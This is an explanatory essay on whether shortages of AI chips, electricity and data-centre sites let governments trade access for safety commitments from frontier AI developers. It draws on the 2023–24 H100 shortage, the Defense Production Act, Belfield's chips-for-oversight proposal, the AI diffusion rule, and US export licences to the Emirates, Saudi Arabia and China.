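# Scarcity of chips, electricity and sites as the source of government leverage over AI developers

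## What makes an input a binding constraint, and when that gives a government leverage

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, depend on AI chips, electricity, and sites where a very large building can draw that electricity from the public network. Governments license chip exports, regulate the electricity network and decide what can be built where. Since 2023, first chips and then electricity have run short, which raises the question of whether a government can trade access to a scarce input for safety commitments. A safety commitment is a developer's promise to test its models, protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, monitor how people use the models, or admit outside auditors. Promises to create jobs or pay for power lines don't count, though a developer may well make both kinds of promise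 in a single deal.

Leverage here means a government's power to obtain something from a developer by granting or refusing access to an input. It is mostly a substitute for law. A legislature can order companies in its own territory to test their models, so it doesn't need to bargain with them. Leverage matters where no such statute exists, or where the developer is in another country.

### From chip factory to running data centre

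An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips but does not make them. TSMC in Taiwan prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The processor then goes through advanced packaging, which joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory so that data reaches it fast enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC also dominates this packaging and that only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory.

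The finished chips go into servers, typically eight to a server, and the servers go into a data centre, which needs cooling, fast networking and a grid connection (the approved physical link through which a site draws power from the public network). Some developers own their data centres. However, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most AI development runs on chips rented from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

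At any given time, one of these inputs usually limits a developer more than the others. Economists call it the binding constraint, meaning that a little more of it would let the developer do more, while more of the other inputs would not.

A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts (kW) including cooling, so running them all takes 140 megawatts (MW). The 1.4 kW figure is realistic, since Sastry and colleagues cite 10.2 kW for an eight-chip Nvidia server, or about 1.3 kW a chip before networking, storage and cooling. If the grid connection delivers only 90 MW, the developer can run about 64,000 chips and the other 36,000 sit idle. Another chip is worth nothing to the developer today because it would also sit idle, but another megawatt would let about 714 more chips run. Electricity remains the binding constraint until the connection reaches 140 MW. After that, chips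 are the binding constraint and another megawatt is worth nothing.

An online teaching calculator from Stanford applies the same principle, which goes back to Liebig's law in agriculture (a crop grows only as far as its scarcest nutrient allows). It compares the yearly growth of chip production (45%), memory bandwidth (28%), networking (35%) and energy capacity (15%), and treats the slowest-growing one as the bottleneck. This is a shortcut (the calculator is labeled a toy), because the binding input depends on how much of each there is, while growth rates show only how those amounts are changing. If the developer above had 300 MW connected, its chips could grow at 45% a year and its electricity at 15% for about three years before electricity became the binding constraint.

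Another chip of the same kind is worth nothing to a developer short of power, but a newer chip that does twice the work per kilowatt is worth a great deal, because swapping it in gets more computing from the same 90 MW. A shortage of electricity can therefore make the newest chips more desirable even while older ones stand idle, so a government that controls the newest chips does not immediately lose its leverage when power becomes the binding constraint.

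### Four conditions for leverage

A government has leverage through an input only if the input is scarce, the government controls who gets it, the developer's alternatives are costly, and the government can credibly threaten to withhold it.

The gains from a shortage go to whoever controls the scarce input. The Stanford page gives Nvidia's margins as an example of how the most constrained layer can charge the most. A government that neither owns the chips nor licenses their sale gains no leverage from Nvidia's position. A county with 90 MW to spare also has no leverage if the developer can find 90 MW in the next county by spring.

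Economists who study how powerful states coerce foreign firms and governments use much the same tests. An essay from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, rules out threats that a dominant state cannot carry out because it does not control the input, and threats that have no value because the target can easily find a substitute. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, add that power rises disproportionately as a state nears control of the whole supply. A state with half the supply of chips or electricity therefore has much less than half the power of a state with all of it, because a developer can buy from the other suppliers, perhaps at a slightly higher price.

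*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant state's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. In principle, a government could do this to a developer by combining chips, grid connection and public contracts in a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In practice, a trade ministry usually licenses the chips, a utility and its regulator handle the connection, and a local council rules on the site, so someone would have to make them act together.

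A state with complete control of an input can also make it scarce for particular buyers, regardless of market conditions. The United States did so in October 2022, when its export rules barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations.

### What a developer will give for access

Let *V* be what access is worth to the developer, *A* what its best alternative is worth, and *C* what the state's terms would cost it. If the developer accepts, it ends up with *V* − *C*. If it walks away, it has *A*. So it accepts only if

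*C* < *V* − *A*

Suppose a grid connection is worth $10 billion to a developer, and the developer's best alternative, such as on-site generation or a site abroad, is worth $9 billion. The developer would then accept government terms that cost it at most $1 billion, the difference between the two. If the connection were worth only $2 billion but the developer had no alternative, it would accept terms costing up to $2 billion, twice as much.

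The state's demands can cost the developer no more than that $1 billion in total. If the state wants $700 million towards new transmission lines, $300 million is left for safety. Much of the cost of a safety term is delay, so suppose each month of pre-release testing loses the developer $200 million in sales. The state can then have its power lines and one month of testing, but the developer would refuse a second month. A government under pressure over electricity bills may well spend the whole $1 billion on the bills, leaving nothing for safety.

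The billion is also an upper limit, and how far below it the deal falls depends on bargaining. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's argument that a dominant state can choose, among the deals that every side prefers to no deal, the one closest to its own ideal. A state without such dominance gets less. Both sides can also change *A*. A developer raises it by ordering turbines or optioning a second site before talks begin. A state lowers it by agreeing common terms with its neighbours, and a neighbour that undercuts those terms raises it again.

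Refusing a developer access also harms the state, which loses tax revenue, construction work and perhaps sales by its chip makers, and may lose ground to a rival country whose developers face no such terms. Call that loss *L*, and call *H* the harm the state expects if it grants access without terms. If *L* is larger than *H*, the state does better to give way once the developer has rejected the terms, and a developer that knows this has no reason to accept them. If *L* is $3 billion and *H* is $2 billion, for example, the state gets nothing, even if the developer would have accepted terms costing it up to $1 billion had it believed the state would refuse access.

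*H* is the government's own estimate. A government that thinks untested models are harmless will put it near zero and sell access for money or jobs, however scarce the inputs are. One that does worry can make its refusal more believable by binding itself in advance, for instance with a statute that forbids an agency to grant access without the terms. A government that expects to deal with many developers also has a reputation to protect, since giving way once encourages the next developer to hold out. Scarcity also makes refusal more believable, because when other buyers are waiting for the same chips or megawatts, the seller can refuse one without losing a sale, though the next buyer may be no more careful.

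### Why chips suit governance, and whether electricity and land do

Research on how control over computing power could help govern AI, known as compute governance, concentrates on chips. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with data, algorithms and skilled people on four properties. They rate computing power high on all four and none of the other inputs high on any.

Computing power is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Few firms supply it. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPU designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. *Domestic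 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), which proposes making chip access conditional on oversight, compares the AI supply chain with nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

Later papers mostly accept this picture but disagree about how long it will last. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the window is narrowing, and notes that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more worried about chips that have already left the factory, which are harder to track than new ones. Epoch AI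 data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten partly support this concern: of 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted, 4.5 million have no traceable owner. Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a developer could reach last year's capability with a third of the chips, which would give developers a better alternative if a government refused them. A developer chasing the frontier gains less from this, because its rivals have the better algorithms too.

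Excludability and concentration help a state control the input and make the developer's alternatives worse. Detectability and quantifiability help it check that the developer kept its side of the bargain. None of the four concerns what the state itself would lose by refusing supply, which is where a threat most easily fails. Supply can also be concentrated in a few firms without being concentrated in one state. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so Washington's control over the chip supply chain depends partly on its allies.

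Electricity is easy to measure, since utilities meter it to the kilowatt-hour, but the reading doesn't show what the power is used for. Ansari notes that power draw alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often such detection raises false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten add that cryptocurrency mines draw power around the clock, as data centres do. The United States has 137 of these mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. Satellites are better at finding the buildings. One classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite spotted every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. That is a single test, but frontier sites are far above 10 MW. For a state that wants to follow frontier training wherever it happens, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About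 AI Development*, still prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres, partly because new methods may let many smaller sites train one model together.

A grid operator can only partly exclude a developer from electricity, because a developer denied a connection can generate its own power, at a cost. The supply is also concentrated only locally. One utility may have complete control over a given site but almost none over the world's supply of suitable sites. By the reasoning of Clayton and colleagues, this leaves the utility with very little power over a developer that can move.

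Electricity can be a more lasting source of leverage than chips. A chip seller has little left to withhold after delivery, but a data center needs power continuously. A developer that has spent billions on a building cannot easily move it, so its alternatives get worse once the site is running. Developers can foresee this and have good reason to insist on long contracts before they build.

Land is the easiest of the three inputs to see and, within one jurisdiction, the easiest for a government to refuse, but the amount available matters little. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that a 10 MW facility fits on about 2,000 square metres. At that density, the halls for a gigawatt (1,000 MW) would cover some 20 hectares, which plenty of places have. The scarce plots are those that can get a large grid connection soon, so a government that offers land without power offers something a developer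 can find almost anywhere.

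## The GPU shortage of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Nvidia's H100 came onto the market four months later. Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, recalls that investors were told the chip had three times the power of its predecessor, the A100, for twice the price. Money for orders arrived fast, with generative-AI start-ups raising over five times as much in the first half of 2023 as in all of 2022 (AIwire, 2023). By August, Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, estimated that OpenAI, Meta, the cloud companies and a few others wanted about 432,000 H100s in total, worth about $15 billion. Pascal called these figures ballpark guesses and said the total counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the developer renting from it. Still, Nvidia's entire data centre business had sold only $4.28 billion in the quarter to April.

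### Packaging, memory and waiting times

Nvidia could not simply order more GPUs, because TSMC could make enough chips but could not package them fast enough. "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023, referring to the company's advanced packaging process. Demand for that process had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Liu said that TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs, as Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC*, and he expected the shortage to last another 18 months, until about March 2025.

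High-bandwidth memory was also scarce, though the evidence is thinner. Pascal believed that nearly all the H100's newest memory came from SK Hynix, because Samsung and Micron had not yet raised production. He quoted an unnamed researcher who called manufacturing it "a nightmare". Pascal estimated that each H100 took about six months to get from the start of production to a customer, so new packaging lines would have taken a while to help. Companies that feared missing out ordered chips they did not yet need, which lengthened the queue for everyone else.

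The table shows how long buyers waited and what renters paid. The wait times for 2023 and early 2024 are estimates by the bank UBS, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. The last wait time comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*, and the rental prices come from Cheah.

| Period | Wait for an H100 | Rent for one H100, per hour |
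|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 to 11 months | $4.70, at times over $8 |
| Early 2024 | 3 to 4 months | about $2.85 |
| Later in 2024 | 8 to 12 weeks | $1 to $2 (August, small lots) |

Complete servers had taken longer to arrive, normally 36 to 52 weeks, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware* (2024).

The easing is best dated to February 2024, when the shorter waits became public and TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) reported that companies with large stocks of H100s had begun to resell them.

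The shortage eased much less for frontier developers. OpenAI and others training their own large models still could not get enough chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that he expected demand to exceed supply all year, CIO Dive reported.

Cheah's account of why rents fell explains the difference. Late shipments finally arrived just as many smaller companies stopped training models from scratch and began adapting free ones such as Meta's Llama 3, which takes far fewer chips. These companies offered their prepaid capacity for resale. The largest developers were leaving the rental market to build their own clusters, so the price of renting a few H100s for a week is a poor guide to what those developers could get. Cheah runs a company that serves models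 on such chips, so he benefits when H100s are cheap. By the time he wrote, Nvidia had sold out of its next generation of chips, Blackwell, for the year ahead.

### Nvidia's queue

US export rules kept the best chips from Chinese buyers, and Nvidia decided which other buyers got them. "We allocate fairly," Huang told analysts in February 2024 (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). He said his aims were to avoid waste and connect partners with end users, according to Entrepreneur.

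Pascal's sources, mostly unnamed executives at smaller cloud companies, said that Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation, asked who would end up using the chips, and added extra chips if it liked the end customer. It favoured well-known names and start-ups with a strong pedigree, and a large order with money up front also helped. CoreWeave, a young cloud company in which Nvidia had invested, had booked some 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, compared with roughly 25,000 at Google Cloud. Pascal also suspected that Nvidia gave less to clouds that were designing rival chips, but called this speculation.

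Nvidia could have ended the queue by raising prices until enough buyers dropped out. It raised them only somewhat, so buyers still had to wait and earlier delivery was a favour Nvidia could grant. This gave Nvidia leverage of its own, which it used to learn who its end customers were and to strengthen friendly cloud companies. Robison points out that this leverage had limits, because buyers who suspected favouritism might order more than they needed or switch to AMD, a rival chip designer.

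Most developers rented their chips, so they never dealt with Nvidia's allocation directly. OpenAI got its chips through Microsoft, and Anthropic through Amazon and Google. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft and Meta each bought as many as 150,000 H100s, three times as many as Google, Amazon or Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Google depended on Nvidia less than the others because it also had chips of its own design. Cheah writes that start-ups without such a partner signed three- to five-year contracts at over $4 an hour, typically paying half or more in advance, to be first in line for a new cluster.

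OpenAI is the clearest case of a frontier developer held back by the shortage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the lack of GPUs was delaying customer fine-tuning, dedicated capacity, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and models that handle more than text. He also said that "the less people use our products the better". If he had to choose, he would have taken more chips for running models over more chips for training them. Microsoft was also short of GPUs, and one of Pascal's anonymous sources said that Microsoft's own employees had to queue for them, probably because OpenAI was using so many. Inflection, a much smaller developer, did better and expected to have 22,000 H100s running by December 2023. It rented from CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and Nvidia had invested in both Inflection and CoreWeave.

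The rents give a rough idea of what a place in the queue was worth. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year, or 87.6 million chip-hours, would cost about $160 million more at $4.70 an hour than at the $2.85 of early 2024, and about $450 million more at $8. The lower figure is more realistic, since few customers can have rented thousands of chips at $8. A government that controlled the queue and let developers in at the ordinary price could have asked for safety terms costing them up to about that much, but Nvidia and the cloud companies collected the money instead.

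### The powers Washington did not use

The US government had a law for shortages, the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Government Accountability Office, Title I lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies in the United States to put certain orders ahead of others. Title III lets the government buy critical goods itself or help pay for new production. Title VII, among other things, lets it gather information from companies.

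Congress has expanded the Act's definition of "national defense" beyond the military to include recovery from natural disasters and other emergencies, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The government used the Act's allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but the power is otherwise largely untested, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

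The Biden administration used the Act on AI developers while chips were short, but only to get information. An executive order in the autumn of 2023 required companies building very large models to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The administration offered no chips in return, and had offered none for the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that July. A commentary in Lawfare criticized even this limited use of the Act, arguing that Title VII was never meant to play so large a role.

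*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposed that the government use the Act to buy GPUs for a public cloud, open at first mainly to agencies and later perhaps to researchers and citizens. Title I of the Act would put the government's order ahead of private ones. The President would first have to find that GPUs were scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not get what it needed without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Dodge thought the shortage justified this, and cited the Biden administration's use of Title I for baby formula in 2022.

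The plan was small because the fund that pays for purchases under the Act is capped at $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriation. At Dodge's price of up to $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 25,000 H100s without servers or networking, while Mark Zuckerberg planned for Meta alone to have more than 340,000 by the end of 2024. Any purchase above $50 million, or about 1,700 chips, would also need approval from Congress unless the President waived the limit. Dodge wanted to weaken the large cloud companies' hold on computing power and did not ask developers for safety commitments.

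On paper, an administration could perhaps have used Title I of the Defense Production Act to move developers that accepted outside testing to the front of Nvidia's queue, since Nvidia is an American company and allocation means deciding who gets a scarce good. But the government would have had to defend a safety condition as a matter of national defence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* rates the Act among the most promising existing powers, but concludes that a full system for licensing frontier models and the hardware behind them "would almost certainly require new legislation". The Act could also only have changed the order of the queue, because TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan set its length.

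The Trump administration later invoked the Defense Production Act for grid equipment, again to increase supply. Its orders named no projects, funding or timetable, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*.

### Belfield's proposal: chips in return for oversight

Belfield's paper, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, proposed a trade that Dodge did not. Developers would get access to the newest AI chips if they joined a regulatory scheme for frontier models. The government would stop those that refused from building up the very large number of chips needed for a frontier training run.

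The scheme would cover models trained with more than about 10^26 operations, roughly five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and regulators would raise that line over time. Few companies could afford such a run, and those few would attempt it only once or twice a year, so Belfield expects the burden to be light. He starts from requirements that governments had already begun to introduce and tightens them in four phases:

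1. Developers notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, possibly in the form of a safety case (a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators submit). Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run.
2. Developers report how they protect their model weights, and the required standard rises over time. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. At the time, he wrote, no company met level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
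3. Companies report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and auditors later receive anonymised usage reports. In one version, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspections could follow.
4. Developers share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, then run tests too, and regulators finally decide whether a high-risk model may go on the market.

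Belfield also sketches an international version, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons. Chip-producing countries would sell large quantities of the newest chips only to countries that an international agency had found to meet its safety standards. Existing export licences would then become a reward for regulating AI.

The scheme does well on control, at least in theory. Belfield thinks a basic registry of advanced chips would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. But a registry only records who has the chips. To overrule Nvidia's choices about who gets them, the government would still need a new law or a bold reading of an existing one.

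Scarcity is less dependable. Waits for the H100 fell from eleven months at worst to about three within a year or so, while Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. Shortages do return, though. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Belfield's scheme might not need a shortage, since a government with the legal power to stop a company accumulating chips can use it when chips are plentiful. But a legislature willing to grant that power could probably require the tests directly. Control over chips would then help enforce the requirement, because a regulator can stop a delivery before any training has happened.

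A developer might also prepare for a refusal by hoarding chips. Belfield thinks this would not work for long, because each generation goes out of date within months or years and a developer has to keep buying. The H100's later history is evidence against this. According to SemiAnalysis, customers in early 2026 were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before, and for some training work the H100 still gave the best value. A developer that was refused Blackwell chips could have kept using its H100s and rented more, though it would have fallen behind rivals with newer chips.

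When there is a long queue for chips, Nvidia loses little by refusing a developer, since another buyer will take them. The government would lose more if an American developer fell behind a foreign one. The Biden administration was worried enough about frontier models to demand test results, but President Trump revoked its order in January 2025, six months before Belfield posted his paper. A developer would have had little reason to fear that the Trump administration would withhold chips over safety tests.

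Belfield's proposal also assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power in very large clusters. He extrapolates to a training run in 2030 that would use 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 GW of power. He concedes that the case for his proposal would be much weaker if larger runs stopped yielding worthwhile gains, if algorithms became much more efficient, if developers could not bring enough electricity to one place, or if they learned to spread training across many sites.

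Frontier developers still buy in bulk. SemiAnalysis describes them signing four- and five-year contracts for clusters of 50 MW, 100 MW or more, and 50 MW is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These contracts don't prove that a training run has to happen in one building, since developers also use the clusters to serve customers. Spreading a run over ten sites would make it harder for inspectors to find, but the developer would still have to buy or rent all the chips, and Belfield's condition applies to getting them. His argument would be weaker if a frontier model came to need far fewer chips, or if many small buyers pooled theirs. Large cloud companies also often sign for a cluster and pass the capacity on to an AI developer, so a registry of chip sales would list the cloud company but not the developer.

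The shortage was at its worst in 2023, when OpenAI was postponing products because it lacked chips, but Nvidia and the cloud companies decided who got chips first. To offer earlier delivery in exchange for safety commitments, the administration would have had to take over allocation within months, using a power it had mostly reserved for metals and medical supplies. Dodge and Belfield both wrote in September 2024, seven months after reports that waiting times had shortened.

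## Chip export licences as a bargaining tool, 2025 to 2026

An export licence is a government's permission to ship controlled chips to a named buyer or country. Since October 2022, exporters have needed one to send the best AI chips to China. So in 2023 the Biden administration already had a working power over chips going abroad, but it would have needed a largely untested one to decide which American developer got chips first. In 2025 and 2026, the Biden and Trump administrations both sought security measures in return for licences, and the Trump administration also sought money.

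### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export licensing system. An exporter such as Nvidia first checks whether its chip is powerful enough to fall under the controls. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a score based on how many operations the chip performs per second and how precise they are. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000. The exporter then looks at where the chip is going, who will use it and for what. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau, which consults other departments and then refuses, approves, or approves with conditions.

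An applicant's chance of getting a licence depends largely on the review policy that the Bureau sets for each type of case. Officials weigh applications on their merits under case-by-case review, but are likely to reject them under a presumption of denial. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Bureau to move a country from one policy to the other without advance notice or public comment.

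TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan, but US controls also cover advanced chips made abroad with US technology, so a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai needs a US licence.

Export licensing gives the US government more direct control over chip supply than any of its other powers. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security routinely decide licence applications, and an exporter that ships chips without a required licence breaks the law.

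### The diffusion rule

The Bureau tried a small version of the trade in October 2024, when it opened its Validated End User programme to data centres. Approved operators could get chips faster, but they might have to give details of their customers and security, and the host government had to promise that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Bureau published a worldwide version, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on how many chips they could buy. The table gives these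 limits in chips roughly as powerful as the H100, following the White House's summary of the rule.

| Buyer in the middle group | Limit |
|---|---|
| One company placing small orders | about 1,700 chips a year, without a licence |
| All ordinary buyers in one country together | about 50,000 chips through 2027 |
| The same, if the government signed a technology security agreement with Washington | about 100,000 chips |
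| A local company with approved-buyer status | about 320,000 chips through 2027 |
| A company from the United States or a close ally with approved-buyer status | 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country |

A local company with approved status could therefore buy more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary buyers in its country combined. To qualify, it had to meet the US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud security, secure its buildings, vet its staff, report on its chips, and limit its dependence on suppliers from embargoed countries. The general requirements would start on 15 May 2025 and the baseline security duties in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models (those trained with more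 than 10^26 operations, the threshold Belfield proposes for his scheme).

STR Trade's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) described the rule's aim as giving large chip clusters to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". The rule resembled Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in which a country earns chips by regulating AI, but it did not require anyone to test a model. Its safety provisions covered only the protection of model weights against theft. The rule would also have affected Microsoft, Google and Amazon, on which some frontier developers depend, because they would have needed approved status to keep expanding in the middle group of countries.

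The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's first requirements took effect, that it would not enforce it. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that the department cited the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomacy, but did not discuss the misuse the rule was meant to prevent. They argue that Washington had never settled what harm it wanted to stop, so it regulated computing power instead, and that limits on computing power are easy to renegotiate when priorities change. Later events fit this explanation, but the new president had already revoked Biden's order on AI testing, and a better definition of harm seems unlikely to have stopped an administration that wanted to sell chips.

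### Licences for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Trump was in Riyadh on the day his Commerce Department dropped the rule. Reuters reported that week that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would get a fifth of them, and American companies building there would get the rest. At the ratio SemiAnalysis gives for Nvidia's GB300 (24,000 chips to 50 MW), 500,000 chips would fill about 1 GW of new data centres every year. Over three years, the middle-group cap would have let ordinary buyers in the country import only a tenth as many chips as the agreement would allow in one.

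In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those they were building at home. They also agreed to bring their national security rules closer to those of the United States, including protections against diversion (the resale or transfer of chips to forbidden users).

The licences arrived more slowly and in smaller amounts. Microsoft said it received permission in September 2025 to ship to the Emirates GB300s equal in computing power to 60,400 of the older A100 chips, on top of the 21,500 A100 equivalents it had built up under licences from the Biden administration. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each allotment would fill about 73 MW of capacity, and G42's was roughly a third of its expected share for one year.

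The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and published few details. The day before, Saudi Arabia had raised its pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. That total covers far more than chips, so the licences can't have led to all of it, and nobody outside the talks can say how much they did.

Neither government announced any term on model testing or outside audit. The closest equivalent is an earlier assurance agreement, which Microsoft and G42 signed with both governments' backing when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft said the agreement covered responsible as well as secure AI. Unpublished conditions may include similar terms, but an administration that had won a safety promise would have had little reason to hide it.

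The Emirates still have approved-buyer status, but in a reduced form. The November 2026 licensing rule exempts deals there that involve only entities Washington has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Chips for China

In China, export licences give Washington leverage over frontier developers themselves, since companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek train large models and want Nvidia's chips. Washington mainly asked for money in return for licences. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the export limits, but in April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for it. In August the administration agreed to grant licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow the much stronger H200, for a 25% share.

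The Bureau published the terms for the H200 and similar chips in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It moved these sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and it expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. To get that review, the exporter must certify or show that:

- the sale delays no American order for any of its advanced chips, and takes no factory capacity from chips meant for American users;
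- total sales of the chip to China and Macau stay within 50% of what American customers have received, measured in computing power;
- no military or intelligence user, and nobody working on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, will use the chips, even remotely;
- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists any who will use the chips remotely from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
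- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission;
- an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment.

The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed, and does not examine AI models. The tests must take place in the United States, so the chips pass through American customs, where the government collects its share through a 25% tariff that Trump imposed the day before the rule appeared. The term on model weights addresses military use rather than model safety. It stops a Chinese cloud company from secretly training a model for the army, but the company can still release a dangerous model after naming its customers.

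Washington could have asked Chinese developers to test their models in return for H200s, but they might not have agreed. The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying the H20, so it could have refused on the developers' behalf, and it had reasons to do so that went well beyond the burden of a few tests.

The two governments also bargain over licensing rules. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded its restrictions on blacklisted companies to cover firms they own, then suspended the expansion for a year that November as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension by only two months, until 10 January 2027, so the threat of wider restrictions remains close.

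### Putting American buyers first

When chips are short, a chip sold to Abu Dhabi or Shanghai could have gone to an American buyer, so refusing an export licence costs the United States less. Suppose a Chinese company wants 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, $3 billion in all, and the government's share is 25%. If Nvidia has chips to spare, a refusal loses Nvidia $3 billion in sales and the government $750 million. If American buyers are queuing, Nvidia sells the chips to them instead, and only the government loses money. Shortage should therefore allow Washington to ask for more in return for a licence.

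Chip scarcity also increases the downside of approving an export licence, because an American developer goes without the chips that are sold abroad. The government's natural response is to demand that American buyers come first, but this uses up bargaining power it could have used to obtain other terms.

The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its annual defence bill in October 2025, would have required chipmakers to certify, before exporting to China or another embargoed country, that American customers had had the first chance to buy. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, and all three stood to get chips sooner. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. It had also denied that making H20s reduced its supply of better chips. Jensen Huang called the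 bill even more harmful to the United States than the diffusion rule. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill in December.

Nvidia's denial that selling H200s to China reduces supply for American buyers is hard to check from outside the company. The H200 is an older design than the Blackwell chips that frontier developers were queuing for, but both come from closely related TSMC production lines and need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so capacity for one can at least partly serve the other. The denial is more convincing where American buyers lack electricity, because the chips sold to China would otherwise have sat idle.

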